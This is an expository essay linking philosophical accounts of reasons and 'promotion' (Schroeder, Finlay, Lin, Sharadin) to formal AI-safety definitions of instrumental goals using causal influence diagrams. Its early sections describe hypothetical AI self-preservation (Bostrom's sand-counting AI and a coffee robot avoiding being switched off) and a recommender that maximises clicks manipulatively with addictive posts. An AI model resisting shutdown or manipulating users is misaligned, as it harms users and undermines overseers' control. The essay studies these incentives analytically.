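# Theories of Reasons and Formal Definitions of AI Goal Pursuit

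## Reasons, desires and the formal vocabulary of goals

In philosophy, a reason for action is roughly a consideration that guides or justifies what someone does. Many reasons depend on what the agent wants. For example, someone caught in the rain has a reason to open an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but not if they would enjoy getting soaked. Defining exactly when an action serves a desire is surprisingly hard. Philosophers usually call this relation promotion, and they have spent about two decades proposing, criticizing and revising definitions of it.

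Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have also written mathematical definitions of something very similar, for a practical reason. A system trained towards one objective may also pursue whatever helps it reach that objective, including things its designers never wanted, and the designers would like to predict those things.

### Three senses of "reason"

Suppose Ana hears pattering outside, takes it for rain, and opens her umbrella as she leaves the house. If it is raining, that fact is a normative reason because it counts in favour of opening the umbrella, and it would be one even if she had never noticed the rain. It is also her motivating reason, the consideration she acts on.

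Now suppose the sky is clear and the sound comes from a neighbour's sprinkler, too far away to wet Ana. Nothing now favours opening the umbrella. Ana still acts in the light of a claim, that it is raining, but the claim is false. Her belief that it is raining still explains her action. An explanatory reason is whatever accounts for the action, and Ana need not have thought about it. For example, she may have mistaken the sound for rain because she slept badly and was not listening carefully.

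The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates these distinctions with Othello, who kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so he lacks even a supposed justification. His belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing. But when Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona and not about his own beliefs, which is why most philosophers now distinguish motivating reasons from explanatory ones.

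A normative reason can be outweighed. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What the speaker ought to do depends on how the two reasons compare. Saying that someone has a reason to do something is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that she ought to do it.

Ana's goal of staying dry helps move her to open the umbrella, but in this vocabulary it is not one of her reasons for opening it, because it is not a consideration in light of which she acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usage is partly a stipulation. How goals and desires bear on normative reasons is a separate and much more disputed question. On the Humean theory of reasons, for example, every reason an agent has is explained by some desire of that agent.

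*Explaining Reasons* defends the view that the word "reason" has a single root meaning, an explanation why, rather than several meanings. On this analysis, a normative reason explains why an action would be good in some way, and a motivating reason is a supposed normative reason that someone acts on. On either view, we can still ask the three questions about Ana: what favoured her action, what she acted on, and why it happened.

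### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This AI need not value survival for its own sake, but it would still have an instrumental reason to survive, because it must exist to keep counting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot must get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it has finished, and each of these becomes an instrumental goal.

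Neither example requires an inner life. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" for this reason, since filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for many people but hardly anyone feels an urge to do it. Calling a goal final also doesn't imply that it is good. Counting sand can be somebody's final goal without having any worth in itself. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often conflate the contrast between final and instrumental goods with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness.

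There are more kinds of means than the coffee robot example illustrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts flicking a switch as a means to lighting a room because it causes the light to go on. It also counts playing one bar as a means to playing a sonata because the bar is part of the sonata. Registering for a conference is a means to attending it because it meets a precondition. A vaccination can be a means to finishing the school year because it prevents an illness that might have kept someone from finishing. A means may also offer only some chance of success.

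The same entry distinguishes having a reason from being coherent. Someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. If she mixes the petrol with tonic, her action fits her beliefs and intentions, yet on a view that ties reasons to her actual circumstances, she has no reason to do it. Some philosophers would say that she has a "subjective" reason, which depends on how she takes things to be, but no "objective" one. The case of Ana and the sprinkler is of the same kind.

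### What promotion is supposed to do

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Sharadin, also opens with the umbrella example. Someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up a sound umbrella. They have no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes, because putting it up will not keep them dry, or if they want to get wet, because they lack the goal. In general, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, only if, and because doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin reports that almost everyone accepts a principle of this kind, and ignores the differences between goals, desires and ends, since an action can promote any of them.

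The difficulty is then in defining "promotes". The encyclopedia entry on instrumental rationality gives a case that challenges the natural definition, on which an action promotes a goal when it is among the causes of the goal's being reached. A doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. The doctor could also give Drug 2, which would at first cancel the effect of Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug that would relieve the pain. Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief, but the patient would have had relief without it. However cheap Drug 2 is, its cost seems enough to decide against giving it, which suggests that the doctor had no reason to give it, rather than a weak one.

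It seems that an action has to make some difference to the goal compared with an alternative, which philosophers call the baseline. An umbrella keeps its owner drier than she would be without one, but no drier than she would be under a shop canopy. In everyday cases people fill in the baseline without noticing, but a definition has to state it.

Sharadin thinks intuition is not enough to settle what it means to promote a goal, because the answer matters to a well-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous. The argument holds that acquiring resources would promote almost any goal, and this premise is only as clear as the word "promote".

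### A recommender in formal terms

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, usually start with a system whose goal is already written down as a number to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses an algorithm that chooses posts to show to a user. The designers want clicks, but they do not want the algorithm to get them by using polarising posts to make the user more predictable. Ward and colleagues give exact numbers for a similar system that maximises viewing. The example below is theirs, with clicks in place of viewing.

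A user prefers either comedy or drama, each with probability one half. The recommender can infer this preference from the user's past behaviour. It then shows a comedy post, a drama post or an addictive post. The user clicks if the post matches the preference or is addictive, and not otherwise.

The recommender's utility is the number that measures how well things have gone by its goal: here 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A policy is a rule that gives its decision for each thing it may observe. With two possible observations and three kinds of post, there are 3 × 3 = 9 such rules, leaving aside rules that involve chance. The expected utility of a policy is its average utility, weighted by probability:

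expected utility = ½ × (utility with a comedy fan) + ½ × (utility with a drama fan)

Showing comedy to everyone has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Matching the post to the user's taste achieves the maximum of 1, and so does showing everyone the addictive post. Ward and colleagues call these two policies "helpful" and "manipulative" and present them as the only optimal deterministic policies, but there are two more, which match one group's taste and show the addictive post to the other group. The utility function doesn't distinguish between the four because it doesn't include the designers' dislike of manipulation.

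A causal influence diagram represents the same situation as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some of its nodes are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest are facts about the environment. For the recommender, arrows run from the user's preference and from the post to the click, and from the click to the utility. Another arrow runs from the preference to the post, which is the agent's decision. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides.

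Without that arrow, the recommender must treat all users alike. Showing everyone comedy earns ½, showing everyone drama earns ½, and showing the addictive post still earns 1. Removing the arrow therefore makes manipulation the only optimal policy, even though the objective is unchanged.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, distinguish the graph from the full model. The graph shows only which variables can depend directly on which others, and the model adds their possible values and probabilities. Some conclusions about a system follow from the graph alone, which is useful when those details are unknown. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the graph cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

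An intervention is a change to one variable from outside the system. It replaces whatever normally sets the variable's value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so its effects travel only forwards along the arrows. Observing a variable, by contrast, can also provide evidence about its causes. Suppose the recommender follows the matching policy. Someone who sees a comedy post appear can infer that the user likes comedy and will click. If an engineer instead forces a comedy post onto the screen, the probability that the user likes comedy is still ½, and so is the probability of a click.

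An intervention can also change how a variable responds to its causes. Ward and colleagues consider a user whom addictive content does not tempt, and who therefore clicks only on a match. The expected utilities then come apart:

| Policy | Ordinary user | User immune to addictive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Match the user's taste | 1 | 1 |
| Addictive post for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| Match comedy fans, addictive post for drama fans | 1 | ½ |
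| Comedy for everyone | ½ | ½ |

Only the matching policy remains optimal. A recommender that kept showing addictive posts to immune users would be failing at its own objective. If it switched to matching, that would give some evidence about why it had shown the addictive posts. The formal definitions rely heavily on such questions about what an agent would do if part of its world were different.

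A diagram can describe the world as it is or as the agent represents it. Ward and colleagues use both readings, which differ when the agent is mistaken, as when someone believes that a glass of petrol is gin. A recommender with a false model of its users may choose the best policy according to that model and still get very few clicks.

Researchers still use and adjust this formalism. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to study whether training can make an AI report its beliefs honestly. They define an agent as something that yields a policy for every intervention on its environment, not as a single policy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) removes utilities from the graph and treats them as functions of the graph's variables. If one agent wants more bicycles and another wants fewer, on this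 treatment the difference is in how they value the number of bicycles, not in any further effect of the bicycles.

### The shared question

The AI literature aims to predict behaviour, whereas a philosopher can ask whether Ana has a reason to open her umbrella without trying to predict whether she will. Bostrom appeals to instrumental reasons to predict what a capable agent will do, and sets aside whether its conduct would be rational in any richer sense. Everitt and colleagues predict the behaviour of trained systems using influence diagrams, which were first developed to help people make decisions.

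The definitions nevertheless have much the same structure. According to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its expected reward. Replacing the second condition with "the event promotes the agent's goal" gives something close to the principle about umbrellas. Related definitions apply to variables instead of events. One is the definition of an instrumental control incentive, which concerns a variable through which an optimal agent's decision affects its utility.

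Increases and differences have to be measured against something. Philosophers learned this from counterexamples, small invented cases in which a definition gave a plainly wrong answer about what someone had reason to do. The technical definitions were mostly written to answer other questions, about which systems are safe to build and what a given objective will encourage. Do the philosophers' counterexamples also cause problems for the technical definitions?

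## Whether desires give reasons

The Humean theory of reasons explains every reason anyone has in terms of desires and promotion. If the theory is right, any mistake about promotion also leads to a mistake about reasons in general. Mark Schroeder has worked out the theory in the most detail, and much of the later debate about promotion starts from his version.

### Ronnie and Bradley

*Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (Schroeder, 2007) begins with the example of a party where there will be dancing, which Ronnie loves and Bradley can't stand. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away, because the two men want different things. Humeans claim that all reasons depend on desires in this way.

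In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder defends generalising from Ronnie's reason rather than from one that everybody shares. He argues that to find out what makes a shape an ellipse, it helps to compare ellipses with egg shapes, because anything the two have in common, such as being round, can't be what distinguishes an ellipse. Similarly, we can compare Ronnie, who has the reason, with Bradley, who doesn't, but a reason that everybody has allows no such comparison. Schroeder calls the argument highly defeasible. Promises and family ties also give some people reasons that others lack, so he has to argue separately that psychology is the better place to start.

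Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* gives an exact formula, which Sinclair, in *Promotionalism, Motivationalism and Reasons to Perform Physically Impossible Actions*, quotes. In slightly simpler words, a fact r is a reason for an agent A to do φ if and only if:

- A has a desire for some outcome p, and
- r is part of the explanation of why A's doing φ promotes p.

For Ronnie, r is the fact that there will be dancing at the party, φ is going to the party, and p is that he dances. *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (Schroeder, 2010) explains that the formula concerns objective reasons, so Ronnie need not know about the dancing. The formula also uses no normative terms, so if it is correct, it explains what reasons are without assuming anything about what is good or what anyone ought to do.

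Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing. His love of dancing is a background condition, which must hold for that fact to be a reason but is not part of the reason. Similarly, a person must meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not part of the president. Because desires are background conditions, several of them can support the same reason. Susan wants coffee, and she also wants to talk philosophy with the people who gather wherever there is coffee. Each desire makes the fact that there is coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, so she would still have that reason if she lost one of them.

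A review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that someone who reminds himself that he likes coffee before he walks to the café may be a plodding thinker, but he isn't reasoning badly. Perhaps people don't mention their desires only because those desires are obvious, just as they explain a fire by the spark without mentioning the oxygen. This dispute is about which part of an explanation to call the reason. On both views, Ronnie's reason depends on his desire and on what would promote it.

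### Mad desires and missing ones

The "too many reasons" objection is that some desires don't seem to give anyone a reason to do anything, though the theory implies that they do. Schroeder's Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. Nobody is likely to give her a spacecraft, so she would have a reason to start building one in her backyard. Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, so she would have a reason to practise her swing.

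Schroeder accepts both implications and tries to explain why they sound false. People usually mention reasons to help someone decide what to do, so listeners assume that any reason a speaker mentions is worth considering. They assume this even more when the speaker doesn't say what the reason is, because almost any action has some trivial point in its favour, and saying only that one exists would be uninformative.

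If this explanation is right, a claim about a trivial reason should sound less absurd once the speaker names the reason, and less absurd again once the speaker admits that it is a terrible one. Schroeder's example is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, namely that it contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. This is about as poor as reasons get, and nobody should even deliberate about it. The claim does become easier to accept as these qualifications are added, though an opponent could reply that enough qualification makes many false claims sound better.

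The explanation also requires Aunt Margaret's reason to have little weight. But she may want her Martian living room more than anything else, and she can't have it without a spacecraft. If strong desires give weighty reasons, she has a very weighty reason to build one.

The "too few reasons" objection is that the theory leaves out reasons people have. Liz, for example, doesn't care about morality, approval or other people's pain. She still seems to have a reason not to torture children, but it is unclear which of her desires would explain it. Similarly, if Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her.

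Schroeder describes three philosophers who drew drastic conclusions from this problem. Gilbert Harman held that moral claims bind only people who have implicitly entered into certain agreements. Philippa Foot held that they give reasons only to people who care about morality, a view she later gave up. J. L. Mackie concluded that all moral claims are false, because they imply reasons for everyone and no such reasons exist.

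Schroeder hopes to avoid all these conclusions by extending what he says about Susan. If two desires can support one reason, perhaps every possible desire supports the reason not to torture. This would require promotion to be very easy to achieve, and Schroeder argues that it is. Suppose a driver wants to be home by six. An ugly road will certainly get her there in time, a pretty road gives her a one per cent chance, and another equally pretty road gives her no chance. She gains something by taking the second road instead of the third, so her desire gives her some reason to take it. Schroeder suggests that behaving morally might promote nearly any desire at least that much.

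But a one per cent chance of getting home on time is a weak reason. The reason not to torture children should be very strong, and equally strong for everyone.

### How much a reason weighs

Schroeder's replies to both objections depend on rejecting a view he calls Proportionalism. On this view, a reason is weightier the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action promotes that desire. Proportionalism fits Ronnie's case well. If his desire to dance were stronger, he would have more reason to go to the party, and if there were many other places to dance, he would have less. Schroeder thinks most Humeans accept Proportionalism because they need an account of weight and this one is readily available.

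His own account starts from the idea that a weighty reason is one that people ought to give a lot of weight when they deliberate. In his example, seeing Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt is a good reason to believe that Tom stole it. If Tom has an identical twin, that is a reason to give the sighting less weight. If the twins' mother says that the other twin is in Bangkok, that is a reason to give the twin's existence less weight, unless she is a notorious liar. The weight of the sighting depends on these further reasons, and the process stops when they run out.

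Schroeder applies the same idea to reasons for action. The correct weight for a reason depends on the balance of further reasons that everyone who deliberates would share. Aunt Margaret's passion for the catalogue is hers alone, so it can't make her reason weighty. The reason not to torture could be weighty for Liz even though acting on it barely promotes anything she wants.

Schroeder acknowledges a serious difficulty for this account in his 2010 reply. The standard for promoting a desire has to be low enough to give everyone moral reasons. But if it is too low, everyone will share a reason to do anything, including to give any consideration any weight. The process of settling weights would then never start, and no reason would be weightier than any other. Schroeder writes, "I honestly don't know if this tightrope walk can be carried off."

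He also scales back his ambition for moral reasons. He had tried to show that any desire whatever could explain them, but now he looks for a desire that all moral agents have. One candidate is a desire for esteem, or at least not to be despised. Children and some animals might then have reasons without having moral ones. But Liz was supposed to be indifferent to approval. If she has no related desire, she isn't a moral agent in the relevant sense, and many people will find it hard to believe that she escapes moral reasons in that way.

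A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Schroeder can't reject Proportionalism anyway. His book defines promoting an outcome as making it likelier than some baseline, which it takes to be the status quo. Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of getting what she wants. She has no reason to do something that would lower the chance to 49 per cent and some reason to do something that would raise it to 51 per cent, so she has more reason to do the second. For any two actions with different chances of success, we can set a baseline between them so that she has a reason to do only the better one. It would be strange if moving the baseline could reverse their order, because the baseline has nothing to do with how the two actions compare.

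This argument shows at most that we have a weightier reason to do what better promotes a desire, not that the reason's weight is proportional to how much the action promotes it. It also compares only different ways of serving one desire, so Aunt Margaret may have more reason to build a good spacecraft than a bad one even if both reasons are negligible.

The argument is a more serious problem for Schroeder's account of moral reasons. Suppose helping Katie would slightly promote a man's desire to be rich, and robbing her would greatly promote it. Based on that desire alone, he has a weightier reason to rob her than to help her. If his reason to help her is strong, his reason to rob her must be even stronger, unless some other desire changes their relative weight.

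In a separate argument about strength of desire, the review suggests that Humeans should start from preferences, since these explain behaviour better than a bare list of what someone wants. But if preferring one thing to another bears on reasons at all, it presumably gives the person more reason to seek what she prefers. This would make Aunt Margaret's reason weighty again, because she prefers her Martian living room to everything else.

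### Whether a bare urge favours anything

Warren Quinn objected to the idea that a desire can give someone a reason at all. He imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought this state might explain why the man turns on a radio but didn't give him even a weak reason to do it.

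Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with Quinn, but give an argument where he relied on intuition. They hold that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has it. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing in favour of what he is doing. Their argument doesn't directly refute Schroeder's formula, because it concerns subjective reasons and the formula concerns objective ones, but Quinn's intuition is still a problem for the formula.

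T. M. Scanlon uses the radio man to support a broader attack on the view that desires give reasons. *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel 2002) describes his view that to desire something, in the ordinary sense, is to have one's attention drawn insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. A man who keeps looking at computer advertisements has a desire of this kind, but whether he has a reason to buy a computer depends on whether he would benefit from one. The desire itself adds no reason, except perhaps a reason to buy the computer to end the distraction.

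In *what we owe each other*, an interview with Marshall, Scanlon says he was surprised to conclude that desires do not themselves provide reasons. Whenever a desire seemed to provide one, he found that the reason really came from some fact about the desire's object, such as that it would be pleasant. He allows a possible exception for trivial cases in which a desire breaks a tie.

Copp and Sobel reply that Quinn's example leaves out too much. If the man's arm simply shoots out whenever he passes a radio, a Humean can agree that he has no desire to turn it on. A desire normally involves thinking about the thing, planning how to get it and objecting to obstacles. If the man does all this, he seems to have a desire even if he sees nothing good about radios, just as a baby can want its mother to cuddle it without any thought of reasons.

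They also question Scanlon's appeal to pleasure. He would say that the reason to eat coffee ice cream is that one will enjoy it, not that one wants it. But if enjoyment is just a certain kind of tingle, why seek that tingle rather than pins and needles? The natural answer is that people like one and not the other, and Humeans count liking as a desire.

Smithies and Weiss take a position between the two sides. They think desires give reasons, but only because a desire disposes a person to feel attracted to what she desires. The radio man has no such feelings. Schroeder could accept their view, since he uses "desire" as a placeholder for whatever psychological state explains Ronnie's reason. If that state has to involve feeling, the formula gives the radio man no reason. Scanlon's argument is harder for a Humean to accommodate, because Scanlon can grant that Ronnie feels attracted to dancing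 and still say that the reason comes from the pleasure of it.

### Reasons that could not move anyone

An older argument for the Humean theory is that a reason must be able to motivate the person whose reason it is, and only desires can motivate people, so every reason requires a desire. Schroeder doesn't rely on this argument. Other Humeans explain reasons by their link to motivation instead of by promotion, a view that Sinclair calls motivationalism.

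In Alan Goldman's version, a fact is a reason for someone to act if and only if she has a relevant concern and, because of that concern, being aware of the fact would motivate her to act if she were rational. Being rational here means having relevant information and coherent desires. Ronnie has a reason on this view too, because learning about the dancing would motivate him to go.

The two views differ on the case of Nate, who loves surprise parties but hates having the surprise spoiled. A surprise party is waiting for him at home. This fact explains why going home would promote his desire for a surprise, so Schroeder's formula makes it a reason to go. But the fact could never motivate Nate in the right way, because finding out about the party would ruin the surprise, so on the other view it is not a reason.

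Sinclair, who defends motivationalism, accepts that Nate has no reason to go home, but adds that going home would still be good for Nate and advisable. This seems to concede most of what Schroeder wants, because a fact that makes an action good for someone and advisable seems to be a normative reason for it. Sinclair can reply that reasons should also be things a person can reason with, and Nate can't reason with the fact that makes going home good for him.

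Sinclair's own examples are about impossible actions. Bob wants to be the first human to reach the moon without technology. Leaving the Earth's atmosphere unaided would make this much more likely, so Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Bob has a reason to do it, although it is physically impossible. A motivationalist can say that Bob has no such reason, since a rational person wouldn't try.

Schroeder couldn't solve the problem by saying that only achievable desires give reasons. Caterina wants to be president of the United States, which is possible. Using telepathy to make every voter intend to vote for her would promote this desire, but such telepathy is impossible.

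Sinclair borrows a reply from Bart Streumer to the suggestion that these are further examples of reasons that weigh almost nothing. If there were reasons to do impossible things, people would presumably have most reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery and the world wars. This reason could hardly be slight, given the suffering at stake. Yet good deliberation doesn't end with people trying to time travel.

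A simpler solution is to say that people have reasons to do only what they can do. Sinclair thinks this is ad hoc, because leaving the atmosphere is related to Bob's desire in the same way that going to a party is related to a dancer's. This criticism seems too harsh, since theories of choice usually start from a set of available options. The recommender in the previous section, for example, chose from only three kinds of post.

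Sinclair's treatment of another example also suggests that the line is hard to draw. A man who wants to dance is tied to a chair with ropes he can't break. Sinclair thinks the man still has a reason to go to the party, even though trying to go would achieve nothing. But unless someone frees him, he can no more go to the party than Bob can leave the atmosphere.

These cases seem to favour promotion slightly. It can handle Bob and Caterina by limiting the available actions, whereas motivationalism implies that Nate has no reason.

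### If the Humean theory is false

Suppose that Katie's need gives everyone a reason to help her, regardless of what they want. Their reasons for particular actions would still depend on whether those actions would help. If Katie needs to get to hospital, someone with a car has a reason to start it and drive her there, but not if the car has no engine.

Non-Humeans can also agree with Schroeder that Ronnie has a reason to go to the party only because he wants to dance, while denying that all reasons depend on desires in this way. Some would add that his desire matters only because of a further reason, such as a general reason to do what one enjoys.

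Other philosophers explain reasons by values instead of desires. Schroeder points out that some of their theories share the structure of his own, since they hold that a fact is a reason when it helps explain why an action would promote something of value. Scanlon's computer buyer likewise has a reason to buy the machine only if buying it would bring him some benefit. So Sharadin can say that almost everyone accepts the link between instrumental reasons and promotion, despite the disagreement about desires. A non-Humean who accepts that link still needs to say what promotion is.

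## Promotion as raising the probability of success

The most prominent accounts of promotion define it by probability. On a probability-raising account, an action promotes a goal when it makes the goal more likely than it is on some baseline. If p(D | A) is the probability of reaching a goal D given an action A, then:

A promotes D if and only if p(D | A) > the probability of D on the baseline

Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* uses a raffle to show why it is attractive to treat promotion as raising the probability of success. Rhys wants to win a bike in a raffle with 500 tickets, so buying n tickets gives him an n/500 chance of winning. He has a reason to buy all 500, because he would then get the bike. But it also seems that he has some reason to buy 50 and more reason to buy 100, though neither would guarantee a win. The probabilistic view easily explains this, because each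 extra ticket raises his chance of winning. It also explains how a losing ticket could have promoted his goal when he bought it.

The difficult part is choosing the baseline. Buying a ticket makes the bike more likely than what?

### Not doing it, or doing nothing

Stephen Finlay compares doing something with not doing it. For him, an action A promotes a goal D if p(D | A) > p(D | not A), so Rhys promotes his goal if he has a better chance of getting the bike with his ticket than he would have had without it.

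Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, gave a counterexample that much of the later literature tries to handle. Debbie wants something and has three buttons in front of her. Pressing A or B would guarantee that she gets it, and pressing C would guarantee that she doesn't. She presses A, but would otherwise have pressed B.

Debbie seems to have promoted her desire, since she did something that made certain she would get what she wanted. To apply Finlay's account, we need the probability that she would have succeeded without pressing A:

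p(D | not A) = p(D | B) × p(B | not A) + p(D | C) × p(C | not A) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Her probability of success given A is also 1. Since 1 is not greater than 1, pressing A didn't promote her desire.

Finlay could accept this result, because Debbie would have lost nothing by leaving button A alone. Behrends and DiPaolo reply that she has more reason to press A than to press C, so she must have some reason to press A. If instrumental reasons depend on promotion, then pressing A promotes her desire after all. The step from "more reason" to "some reason" isn't completely safe, since she might have more reason to press A only because she has a reason against pressing C.

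Finlay could also say that Debbie's action was pressing A or B, so not doing it would have meant pressing C. Behrends and DiPaolo answer that this description needs some ground, such as an intention to press whichever of the two was handier. We can rule that out by adding that Debbie had a separate reason to prefer A, and so intended to press A in particular.

Schroeder's baseline is the agent doing nothing. This baseline gives the expected answer about Debbie, as long as she would have failed by doing nothing. But Behrends and DiPaolo give two more cases.

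Behrends and DiPaolo describe a case in which Julie knows that pressing a button will get her what she wants. She doesn't know that if she leaves it alone, a man called Black will secure the same result. She presses it, so Black never has to act. Her probability of success would have been 1 if she had done nothing, so on Schroeder's account she didn't promote her desire. They find this hard to believe, because Black played no part in what happened. His role comes from Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about moral responsibility, in which someone stands ready to intervene but never needs to.

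In the other case, Black has arranged things so that Austin will get what he wants if and only if he does nothing. Austin obviously has a reason to do nothing. But on Schroeder's account, an action promotes a desire only if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, so doing nothing can never promote a desire.

Elson gives a more everyday version, in which someone offers you £1000 to do nothing for ten minutes. The general problem, which Elson calls the sticky baseline, is that if promoting a goal means doing better than the baseline, nobody can have a reason to stay at the baseline. The result can be softened, because everything else Austin could do would work against his goal, so he has reasons against all of it. Doing nothing is then what he has most reason to do, even though he has no reason in favour of it. That is the right conclusion about what Austin should do, but the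 offer of £1000 looks like an ordinary reason in favour of sitting still.

### Goals that are already certain

Debbie and Julie are counterexamples only if someone can promote a goal that was going to be reached anyway. Lin (2018), in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion*, and Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, both deny this. Fischer sets out the argument they reject in three steps:

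1. On Schroeder's account, an action doesn't promote a desire that is certain to be satisfied with or without it.
2. Such actions do sometimes promote the desire.
3. So Schroeder's account is false.

Fischer thinks the second step is wrong. In his example, a letter has arrived and all he wants is to read it today. He could fetch it from the post box, but if he doesn't, his wife will bring it to him later. Fetching it would change how he comes to read the letter, but not whether he reads it. Fischer argues that a Humean can care only about whether he reads it, because on the Humean theory only desires make an action matter, and he has no desire about how the letter reaches him. Fetching it would also take him past the bathroom, but nobody thinks that this counts in favour of going, and it is unclear why being the cause should count either.

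He explains the opposite intuition by saying that causing something and making it more likely nearly always go together in ordinary life. People could therefore be thinking about probability when they judge that someone who causes a result has promoted it.

The blog post *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015) reaches the same conclusion from the weight of Julie's reason. Any real reason should be able to outweigh something, but if pressing the button had even the slightest downside, Julie would do better to leave it to Black. Her supposed reason therefore has no weight, so it isn't a reason. The earlier example of the doctor and the superfluous Drug 2 also supports this conclusion.

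A reader of the post objected that the argument proves too much. If two buttons would each deliver what someone wants, a slight drawback to pressing either would be enough to favour the other, so she would seem to have no reason to press either. The reply was that she has a reason to press one or the other rather than leave both alone. Julie's corresponding reason would be to press her button or not press it, which she can't fail to do.

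This seems right about Julie. Elson points out that Smith will be dead by the end of the century whether or not anyone shoots him, so shooting him today doesn't promote his being dead by then. Denying that Julie promotes her desire is still counterintuitive, since she does exactly what gets her what she wants. But some of the intuition that she promotes it may come from her not knowing about Black. Pressing the button is sensible given what she believes, so she has a subjective reason to press it even if she has no objective one.

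Debbie's case is harder to dismiss than Julie's. Julie will get what she wants whatever she does, but Debbie will get it only because she isn't going to press C. If certainty of success is enough to rule out promotion, Debbie has no reason to press A, even though pressing C would make her fail. Fischer's argument also doesn't help Schroeder with Austin's case, because Austin's success depends entirely on what he does.

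### The moment before the act

Lin proposes that to promote something is to make it more likely than it previously was. We compare its probability at two moments in the actual course of events, so we don't have to ask what the agent would have done instead. Austin, for example, might have moved, so his chance of success was below 1. When he does nothing, it rises to 1, so he promotes his desire.

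As Elson explains, Lin thinks the story about Debbie leaves out an important detail, namely whether there was any chance, before she acted, that she would press C. If there was, pressing A promoted her desire because it made her success more likely. Otherwise, she was already certain to succeed, so pressing A didn't promote it.

Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, offer a counterexample about a man called Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon. He can train regularly, train sporadically or not train at all. He is conscientious, so he will probably train regularly. To find his chance of finishing before he chooses, we multiply the chance of each choice by the chance that he finishes if he makes it, and add up the results:

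| Bertie's choice | Chance that he makes it | Chance that he then finishes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular training | .88 | .95 | .836 |
| Sporadic training | .10 | .20 | .020 |
| No training | .02 | .001 | .00002 |
| Total | 1 | | about .856 |

If Bertie begins to train sporadically, his chance of finishing falls from .856 to .2. On Lin's account, sporadic training therefore works against his goal, even though it makes him 200 times more likely to finish than no training would.

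The problem arises because Bertie is disposed to train regularly. A lazy runner might have a .88 chance of not training and only a .02 chance of training regularly, with everything else the same. Before he chooses, his chance of finishing is about .04, so sporadic training raises it to .2 and promotes his goal. Both men want the same thing, and sporadic training would improve their fitness equally, yet on this view only the lazy runner has a reason to do it, which is strange.

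Bertie shouldn't train sporadically when he could train regularly, but this shows only that he has more reason to train regularly. Lin knows about such cases and suggests that it may be worth accepting the odd results if the rest of the theory is good enough.

Elson raises a related objection using a case without button B, where Debbie can only press A and succeed or press C and fail. If promotion means raising the probability of success, she has a reason to press A when there is a tiny chance that she will press C, but not when she is certain to press A. So we could never explain why she was certain to press A by saying that she had a reason to and was certain to act on it.

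Lin replies that it is unclear whether anyone is ever completely certain to do something. Elson answers that invented cases are normal in this debate, and that this one is no more contrived than the original story about Debbie. Such cases look less exotic when the agent is artificial. If the recommender described earlier follows a deterministic policy of matching each user's taste, it shows comedy to a comedy fan with probability 1, at least in the model.

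A comparison over time also requires a rule about which desires count. Sharadin and Dellsén imagine someone who doesn't yet want a fig biscuit, but who will want one in six days unless he learns that he is severely allergic to figs. On the seventh day he will receive one whatever happens. If he locks himself in his room, he is less likely to be told about the allergy, and so more likely to form the desire and have it satisfied. Yet locking himself in hardly seems to promote the desire. They suggest counting only desires that already exist when the comparison starts.

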